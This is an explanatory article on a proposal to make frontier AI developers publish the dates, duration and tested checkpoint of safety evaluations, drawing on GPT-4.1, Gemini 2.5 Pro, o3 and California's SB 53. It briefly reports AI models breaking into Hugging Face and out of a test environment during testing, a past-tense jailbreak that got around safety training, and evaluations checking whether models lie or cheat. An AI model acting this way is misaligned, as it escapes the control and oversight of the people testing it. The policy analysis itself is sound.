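# Mandatory disclosure of testing duration and evaluation dates for frontier AI models

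## What is tested before release, and what the proposal would publish

A proposed rule would require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish when they ran a new model's safety evaluations, how long the evaluations took and which version of the model they tested. Developers already publish long documents about what their evaluations found, but for many models the public cannot tell whether the testing lasted two days or two months.

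The rule concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions, whereas older AI programs did a single job. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use the computing power used in training as a proxy. The European Union sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and tracks the rules on them, a company that trains a model with at least that much computing power and deploys it in the EU must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office decides otherwise. Developers have also decided for themselves which models count as frontier. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model",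 according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of a general-purpose model into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a vast amount of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternates between further training and tests until the model meets its specification.

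Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Further training changes these weights, so two checkpoints from the same week can answer the same question differently. The developer has to choose which checkpoint to test and which to release, and the one it tests may not be the one it releases.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover the risk of biological weapons. To test for this risk, evaluators may give the model questions about faulty laboratory protocols and compare its score with that of human experts. They may also attack the safeguards, for example by rewording a dangerous request that the model has refused.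 Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful prompt into the past tense got around a model's safety training. To test tendencies, evaluators place the model in an invented situation, such as an office job where a rule stands in the way of the task, and watch whether it lies or cheats.

The developer's own staff usually test a model first. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, internal teams typically assess what the model can do, and then whether mitigations such as filters and refusal training keep the risk down. Outside testers can add to either assessment.

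These outside testers, or independent evaluators, include nonprofits such as METR, companies, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Evaluators' access to an unreleased model depends largely on the goodwill of the company that built it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says of dealing with these companies that "you have to stay on their good side".

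Most external evaluators get what *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot see its internal workings. The time they get ranges from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. For GPT-5, METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had four weeks of access before release and spent about three of them on evaluation. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

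If evaluators find a problem, the developer may train the model further, add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or limit who can use it. Further training produces a new checkpoint, and someone then has to judge whether the earlier results still apply or the evaluation has to run again. Managers compare the results with the company's safety policy, which often contains if-then commitments, such as applying stronger safeguards if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that danger.

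A developer releases a model by making it available to outsiders for use beyond testing. The release normally comes with a safety report, which developers usually call a system card or model card. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) say in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that such a report builds trust by giving evidence for safety claims, and lets third parties criticise the methods and learn from them.

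In practice, evaluations run during training as well as after it, and a company's employees may use a model well before the public does. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. The Axios article that quotes him also mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. A rule that counts only the days before public release would miss these risks, unless its drafters extend it to internal use.

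### What a day of testing buys, and what it costs

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. These evaluators rely on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and existing prompts, and usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access lets them write tests for the particular model, fix faults in their own software and run each test enough times to trust the statistics. The main danger of stopping early is a false negative, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

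A virology test that Reed and colleagues examined shows how further testing can overturn a reassuring result. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question, so the newer model seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The first result was not due to haste, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, but evaluators with little time are the least likely to try a second version of a test.

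Calendar time is a rough measure of how much testing was done. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays constant, so a longer window means more expert hours. But a longer window may not allow much more testing if access to the model is capped. According to Axios, independent evaluators often share a single connection with a cap on its use, and they reach the cap quickly.

Each day of testing costs the developer money, because employees have to supervise the outside testers and large tests use expensive computing power. Delaying the release usually costs more. A developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while much of the harm that testing might prevent would fall on other people.

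Some invented figures show how this distorts the decision. Suppose another week of testing costs a developer $10 million in lost sales and prevents, on average, $30 million of harm, of which $5 million would fall on the developer through lawsuits and departing customers. Waiting would leave society at least $20 million better off but the developer $5 million worse off, so the developer releases. If a rival is about to launch, the lost sales grow and the case for waiting weakens further. Each company might accept the delay if it knew the others would do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) therefore compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all end up worse off when everyone defects. Investors add to the pressure, with roughly 40% of the stock market now dependent on AI.

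Customers could correct some of this by preferring well-tested models, if they could recognise them. A hospital comparing two models can measure their price, speed and accuracy on its own tasks, but it cannot tell whether one developer spent six weeks looking for dangerous behaviour and the other four days. Years of ordinary use may not reveal the difference, because the worst failures are rare. Economists call such a product a credence good, one whose quality the buyer has to take on trust. People who never use the model know even less about its quality, yet they too may suffer if it helps someone attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues write that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal evaluations, but that much of this information stays inside the company.

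### The three facts

The proposal addresses one part of this gap. For each frontier model that it releases, a developer would publish:

- **Dates:** the first and last day on which it ran a stated evaluation, which together mark the testing window.
- **Duration:** the length of the testing in a stated unit, such as working days, staff hours or computing time.
- **Checkpoint:** the saved version of the model on which the evaluation ran.

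An entry might record that biological-risk evaluations ran from 1 to 12 March, took 160 staff hours and used the checkpoint of 26 February. If the developer released a later checkpoint on 19 March, a reader could work out that these tests ended a week before release and were not run on the released version.

Any one of these facts can mislead without the others. A 12-day window may contain four days of work; as miclchen points out, an evaluator who gets access seven days before launch does not necessarily have seven days to evaluate. A thorough month of testing may concern a checkpoint that the developer later changed. No wording of the requirement can remove this problem, because developers keep working on a model while others test it. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days the model may change so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

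Others have asked for much the same information. In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), a letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK to the head of Google DeepMind, after the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. They wanted to know, for every release, which outside bodies had tested the model and "the exact timelines of their testing procedures". Researchers trying to make evaluation results easier to interpret have proposed similar items. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three safety reports, includes the exact model version tested and the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, but not the dates of the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, goes further, with entries for results from pre-release checkpoints, differences between the tested and released versions,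 and the timeline from running an evaluation to releasing its results. Developers can ignore all of these, whereas a mandatory rule would add the three facts to the documents that California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice already call for.

The rule assumes that developers will test for longer if they expect objections to short tests. If journalists, customers and legislators can see that a developer tested a model for four days, some of them will object. In the hypothetical figures above, an extra week of testing left the developer $5 million worse off. If news of a short test would also cost it $6 million in cancelled contracts, the extra week would be cheaper.

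The claim depends on readers who understand the entry and have some way to respond to it. It also assumes that the length of testing indicates how thorough it was. A developer could give its testers a month with a model but few resources, while another that automated its tests could do a week's work in a day and appear careless because the reported time was short.

### How disclosure differs from a minimum testing period

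A disclosure rule lets developers decide how long to test. A company could test for two days and comply in full as long as it published that fact, whereas a rule setting a longer minimum testing period would forbid this.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in April 2025 for a stricter rule, a minimum testing period. annawang (2026) later proposed a detailed version in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Under that plan, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. Until a set number of days has passed, the company may use that checkpoint for little besides safety testing. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Because the wait restricts use inside the company, it would take effect well before public release.

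A minimum testing period works without outside scrutiny, but its drafters have to choose a length that suits both a minor update and a large jump in capability, and developers may treat the minimum as the target. It can also distort how developers work. annawang decided against blocking the training of the next checkpoint during that period, because this would give developers a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. Disclosure doesn't require a set length and requires little of developers beyond good records, but it has no effect unless other people act on the information.

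Both rules depend on the same definitions. Nobody can enforce a ten-day wait, or interpret a published figure of ten days, without knowing when the ten days began and which checkpoint they apply to. The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether developers can state the dates, duration and checkpoint so that the entries mean the same thing across companies and outsiders can check them. It also depends on whether having to publish them would make developers test for longer, or only describe the same testing more carefully.

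## Working out when a model was tested from public records

Outsiders have to work out how long a developer tested a model from documents written for other purposes. The useful evidence is the release announcement, the date of the safety report, any dates or durations in that report, and independent evaluators' statements about when they had access. Journalists and campaigners closely examined the records for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. For both models, the public evidence sets outer limits on the testing period but does not give its actual dates.

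### Where to look, and what each date proves

The release date is usually easy to find. OpenAI's public release notes, for instance, give 5 March 2026 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But some releases have no single date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI "began rolling out" GPT-6 Astra a few days before Sunday 6 September. Labels cause more trouble, because a developer may open a model to the public as an "experiment" or a "preview" and count the release from a later day. It is safest to record the first day on which outsiders could use the model for anything beyond testing, along with the label it had then.

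The date on a safety report, such as the 4 May 2026 on the cover of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), is its publication date. Any test with results in the report must have finished before the report came out. The tests in a report published on release day therefore ran before release, but if the report follows three weeks later, some of them may have run while the public was already using the model.

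Developers also revise these documents, so the visible date may be that of the latest revision. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, seven cards for older models in the Gemma family, from Gemma 1 to PaliGemma 2, carry the note "Updated 25 February 2025", which doesn't show when each card first appeared. Archived copies of web pages avoid this problem. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* used copies from April and May 2025 to show what Google had changed in its Gemini card.

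A reader looks in the report for the dates of tests and the hours or days they took. If the developer gives neither, the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data end, can serve as a crude substitute. Nobody can test a checkpoint before its training data exist, so the cutoff is the earliest that tests of the released model could have started. The release date is the latest that testing before release could have ended.

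Independent evaluators sometimes publish exact dates. The exact dates of METR's access to GPT-5, for example, are public. But such dates cover only the evaluator's own work, and the developer's staff may have started earlier or tested other risks for longer.

### GPT-4.1: a release without a report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025. Willison (2025) noted the same day in *GPT-4.1* that the models were available only through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build them into their own software.

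When TechCrunch asked OpenAI about a safety report, the company answered that the model was not a frontier model and that "there won't be a separate system card". Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, quoted the reply the next day.

OpenAI's own figures give its reason some support. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, compares the model with o1, an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o1 scored 75.7% to GPT-4.1's 66.3% on a set of hard science questions, and 74.3% to 48.1% on a mathematics competition. Kahn and Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that two days after the launch, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

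On software engineering, however, GPT-4.1 resolved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in software projects, compared with 41% for o1 and 33.2% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. No model in OpenAI's table did better than GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan add that OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks, which the company judged to be below the level that would stop a release. OpenAI was now advertising GPT-4.1 as the more capable model, and outsiders could not tell whether its risks had crossed that level.

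The launch announcement reports performance in detail but includes no results from safety evaluations. OpenAI says it left out 23 of the 500 software problems because they would not run on its systems, and that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. It also names companies that tried the model before launch, including Thomson Reuters, which tested it on legal documents, and the investment firm Carlyle. Outsiders therefore had access to the model before 14 April, but OpenAI does not say when.

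A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI opened a "safety evaluations hub", a web page with scores for several models, including GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reports that the scores cover how often models make things up, produce harmful content, follow instructions and fail to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). OpenAI called the results a "subset" of its evaluations, and Engadget observed that the company both runs the tests and chooses which to publish. The page proves that OpenAI had run some safety tests on GPT-4.1 by 14 May, but not that it had run them by 14 April.

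SplxAI, an outside company that sells attack testing of AI systems, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran it through more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help. Instructions written from scratch worked better, but took the testers four to five hours.

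The finding matters to a business that swaps one model for another and keeps its old instructions. It has little bearing on whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a weapon. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. Anthropic later examined GPT-4.1 too, when it and OpenAI tested each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists deception and resistance to jailbreaks among the subjects. Both tests came after release, so neither helps show when OpenAI did its own testing.

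When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The framework focuses on deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold and whose risks are not covered by an existing safeguards report. This lets a developer treat a new model as a variation on an old one and rely on earlier work. That is a defensible way to use limited testing time if the judgement about the new model is right, but the public could not check that judgement.

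OpenAI gives June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so testing could have begun at any time in the ten months before release. The public record is equally consistent with two days of testing and two months.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a report three weeks late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025. The announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, and Google published no model card with it.

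On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) published the statement a week later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, when there was still no model card. According to PauseAI's timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation on 3 April, saying that the company had not published a card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

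Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He objected in particular that it gave no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into dangerous output such as instructions for a biological weapon.

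Google revised the card within weeks. By 28 April it mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, according to PauseAI. The 9 May version, Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, covers both the March model and a new one with the date 6 May in its name. In it, Google says its development teams ran evaluations "continuously throughout and after the model's training", and staff outside those teams ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the decision to release. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google also tests whether a model is nearing what it calls critical capability levels, at which the model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google's description of these evaluations and its summary of the results include no dates or durations.

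In the 2 April statement, the spokesperson said that "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations" had taken place before release. The spokesperson did not mention the tests for critical capability levels, though those may also have been done before release, since the list began with "including". But Google writes in the May card that evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach those levels. If Google relied on this reasoning, it could have released the model in March and finished the new tests afterwards.

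In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for assistance with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level. Google responded with a plan to test more often and speed up its safeguards. For the 6 May model, it repeated only part of the cybersecurity tests and otherwise relied on the March results. The test date for that model therefore depends on the kind of risk.

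Google gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which narrows the window more than the cutoff did for GPT-4.1. A checkpoint trained on data up to that cutoff could have been tested at most 12 weeks before the release on 25 March. Results that appear only in a later version of the card could date from any time up to that version's publication.

In April, Google would not tell Fortune whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, although it had given the institute earlier Gemini models. According to PauseAI, neither the longer technical report released in late June nor the others Google published that spring named the external testers.

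In a letter from PauseAI UK dated 29 August, British parliamentarians focused on this omission. They asked for exact testing timelines and rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They also asked Google to adopt that definition and publish a timetable for future reports. They wrongly dated the first card to a month after release, when it came out after 22 days.

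In a statement to Fortune, Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the UK institute and other outside testers take part in "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google has since said that it gave the institute the model only after 25 March. The statement about checks was accurate, but because it gave no date, a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the checks came before release.

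The dispute over the label also affects how late the card was. It was 22 days late counting from the day the public could first use the model. PauseAI's timeline lists the "preview" version as available on 16 April, the day the card came out, so the card was on time if the experimental stage is ignored.

### What testers told the Financial Times

People who take part in testing can supply figures that documents lack. On 11 April 2025, three days before the release of GPT-4.1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised the change as one from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently received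 "just days" for testing.

Testers had six months with GPT-4 but days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers have recently had less than a week in some cases, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The difference might matter because some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, as Windows Central recounts. Testers who stopped after a week would have missed them, unless their methods had since improved a great deal.

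OpenAI replied that its testing methods had improved. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, pointed to automated testing and said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". As The Decoder and Obsolete report them, neither reply includes the number of days spent on testing.

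The story has eight sources, so it is unlikely to rest on one disgruntled employee, but its figures are hard to interpret. "Six months" is how long a model was tested overall, whereas "days" is how long particular people had to test one, and an individual tester of GPT-4 may have had far less than six months. The story also appeared five days before OpenAI released o3, so testing may not have finished. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders cannot ask them which evaluations they ran or when they received the model.

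Longer testing would not necessarily address some of the complaints. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, to see what a determined attacker could get out of them, but the newspaper found that it had done so only for older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it later changed. OpenAI defended this by saying the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

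### Applying the same steps in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, describes some testing choices in detail. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task but would not.

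How evaluators score refusals affects what a testing time means. They may spend days getting around a model's refusals to find out what it can do. They can save that time, and err on the side of caution, by assuming the model can do whatever it refuses to do. A short test scored this way could be more trustworthy than a longer one that treated each refusal as a sign of inability. Martino Lena includes the decision about when to stop testing among the judgements that shape a model's safety profile but that developers do not have to disclose as decisions. A published end date would show when a developer stopped testing, but the developer would need to explain separately why it stopped then.

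The public record shows that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena allows that good faith, commercial judgement or outside pressure could explain either decision. The institute's lack of access does not show that Anthropic's own staff tested in a hurry. It became public within weeks, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for five months before Google said clearly whether the institute had been given access before release.

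The table sets these cases side by side. "Not stated" means that the developer gave no testing date or duration in the material named.

| Model | Release and safety report | Testing time on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Released 25 March 2025; first card 16 April | Google's tests: not stated in the evaluation summaries of its May card. UK AI Security Institute: none before release |
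| GPT-4.1 | Released 14 April 2025; no safety report; some results on 14 May | Not stated in the launch announcement |
| o3 | Released 16 April 2025; report the same day | Days, according to the Financial Times' sources, as The Decoder relates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May version) | 6 May 2025, going by the model's name; card updated 9 May | Not stated in the card's evaluation summaries |
| GPT-5 | Released 7 August 2025 | METR: about three weeks of evaluation within four weeks of access |
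| Mythos 5.1 | Released in 2026 | UK AI Security Institute: none before release, according to Martino Lena |

The only figures in the last column concern outside evaluators or come from anonymous testers. The dates for GPT-5 are exact, but they cover METR's work and not OpenAI's.

### Why a late report does not prove short testing

Critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro often took the missing model card as a sign of hurried testing. Bankston thought the card's delay and thin contents suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before release, and perhaps still hadn't by mid-April. He also suggested that Google might have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

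The dates fit the policy explanation fairly well. A Google executive said there was no card because the release was experimental, and the card appeared on the day that PauseAI lists the preview version as available. This suggests a publication rule tied to the model's label, though the company could also have had a testing backlog. A card may even come late because evaluators keep testing after release and the developer waits for their results. OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card in early 2025, and the delay alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

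A prompt safety report doesn't prove that testing was adequate, either. OpenAI published o3's report on release day, although testers had told the Financial Times that they got only days with the model. A company under pressure can publish promptly because it stopped testing early. Under rules that set only a publication deadline, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have failed and o3 would have passed, regardless of how well either model was tested.

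A reader needs the last day of each evaluation and the release date to separate the two problems. Google's cybersecurity result shows why these dates matter. If the model crossed the early-warning threshold before 25 March, Google released the model knowing that it needed a response plan. If the result came in April, the public had been using the model for days or weeks before Google knew.

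## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require almost the same contents in a report. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish when it tested a model, how long the testing took or which checkpoint it tested.

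SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly presents SB 53 as a way to carry out the report's recommendations, and calls its approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also traces the law's approach to the report. The state trusts developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the developers' claims.

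### The transparency report, item by item

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Section 22757.12(c) requires every developer of such a model to publish seven items. The only date among them is the model's release date. The others are the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

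A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its own safety framework. A risk counts as catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The summaries don't have to cover tests for lesser harms, such as how often a model makes things up.

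Developers must publish the report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required items. A report published on time shows that the assessments it summarises ended by release day, but not when they began or how long they took.

The summary on third-party evaluators comes closest of the four to covering time. The act does not define "extent", which could include the number of days an evaluator had with the model but could equally mean the number of evaluators, the risks they examined or the kind of access they had. OpenAI could have written that METR had four weeks of access to GPT-5, but the text does not rule out writing only that METR had assessed the model.

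The legislature says in the act's findings that developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient, and calls for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The transparency report is mandatory, but the act sets no standard form for the summaries. A large developer could write that it had assessed a model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model had reached none of its thresholds, and that one outside organisation had helped. This would arguably meet the requirements for the first three summaries without revealing how long the work took.

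### Other provisions that could bring out testing times

Large developers must also publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses third parties and how it reviews assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer promised in its framework to test every model for at least four weeks, stopping after three would break the law. The fourth summary would also have to cover the testing period, as a step taken to fulfil the framework.

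No developer has to make such a promise, and the risk of a penalty gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer can also change its framework later. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and the act doesn't specify which version it must follow in the meantime. Even so, a company that cut its promised testing period from four weeks to one would have to explain the cut publicly.

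The act encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them to. A separate, slightly stronger provision requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most developers began publishing testing dates, the others would have to describe their approach to the practice, but could still decline to adopt it.

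SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer would clearly risk violating this rule if it advertised six weeks of biological-risk testing when its records showed six days, but not if it said nothing about testing time. A figure that is true but selective, such as a long testing window in which little testing took place, is harder to judge.

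A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Leaving a testing date out of the original document isn't a redaction, so this rule doesn't require the developer to keep a record of that date.

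Regulators and employees may know more than the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. California's act protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This provision does not mention journalists, so it would not have covered the testers who spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI in 2025. A short test is also not a violation in itself, unless the developer's framework promised a longer one.

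Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. In the invented example from the first section, another week of testing cost a developer $10 million in lost sales. That developer would lose less by breaking a promise to test for another week and paying the maximum penalty, unless the publicity also drove away customers.

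### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the law

OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. SB 53 would have taken that decision out of OpenAI's hands, because it covers any general-purpose model whose training compute passed a set threshold, regardless of how the model compares with its rivals. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer cannot restart the count by building a new model on top of an old one.

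If GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report by 14 April 2025, including summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If it was below, OpenAI would not have had to publish one, even though the model beat its predecessors at software engineering. The report doesn't have to state how much computing power was used in training, so outsiders would have had to rely on estimates. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, considering, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

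OpenAI could also have presented GPT-4.1 as an update of GPT-4o, and would then have owed a report only if the model was "substantially modified". The act lets developers define this term but requires them to explain in their frameworks how they decide. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o in software engineering suggests that it was substantially modified. But under a framework based only on whether a model has moved closer to a danger threshold, OpenAI could treat it as a minor revision. The developer would have to test the model to find out whether it had moved closer, and if it had not, the public would see neither the tests nor their dates.

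The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label would have mattered less under SB 53. Under that law, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. Most people who open a free chatbot want help with their own tasks, which would have weakened any argument by Google that the public was helping it evaluate an experiment. If the model was above the threshold, its report would have been due on 25 March 2025, and Google would have broken the law by publishing its model card late.

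Google partly relied on its March results for the 6 May version. If that version had counted as substantially modified under Google's framework, a second report would have been due on its release, but the updated card is dated 9 May.

A card published on time might also have shown whether Google knew before release about the model's early-warning result for cyberattacks. If the card had contained no cybersecurity results, readers could have asked why. SB 53 therefore improves on the 2025 record by separating tests completed before release from later ones, provided that developers publish on time and keep the original version available. Even a card published on time would not have shown whether Google's testing was hurried, and Google could still have described its unnamed outside testers in one sentence.

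### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation gave an early indication of how a published commitment works in practice.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet the California requirement. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI must assign a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it must apply. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None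 of the three system cards included a tier for any of the four risks.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices correspond to particular legal requirements. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

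OpenAI's defence depends on whether the newer framework is a set of promises or a guide to promises made elsewhere. If OpenAI was bound to assign tiers and did not, it failed to comply with its framework. If it assigned them privately, the tiers were results of its assessments, and OpenAI would have to argue that a summary of results can leave them out. A campaign group made the accusation, not the attorney general, and a court might accept OpenAI's reading. Even if a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, the total would be $3 million.

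The Midas Project needed no inside information, because the commitment was specific enough for an outsider to look for the tiers in a system card and find them missing. A promise in a framework to publish the first and last day of each evaluation would be just as easy to check. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law lets developers set their own commitments: it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that had never promised tiers would not have been accused of omitting them, and the same would be true of dates.

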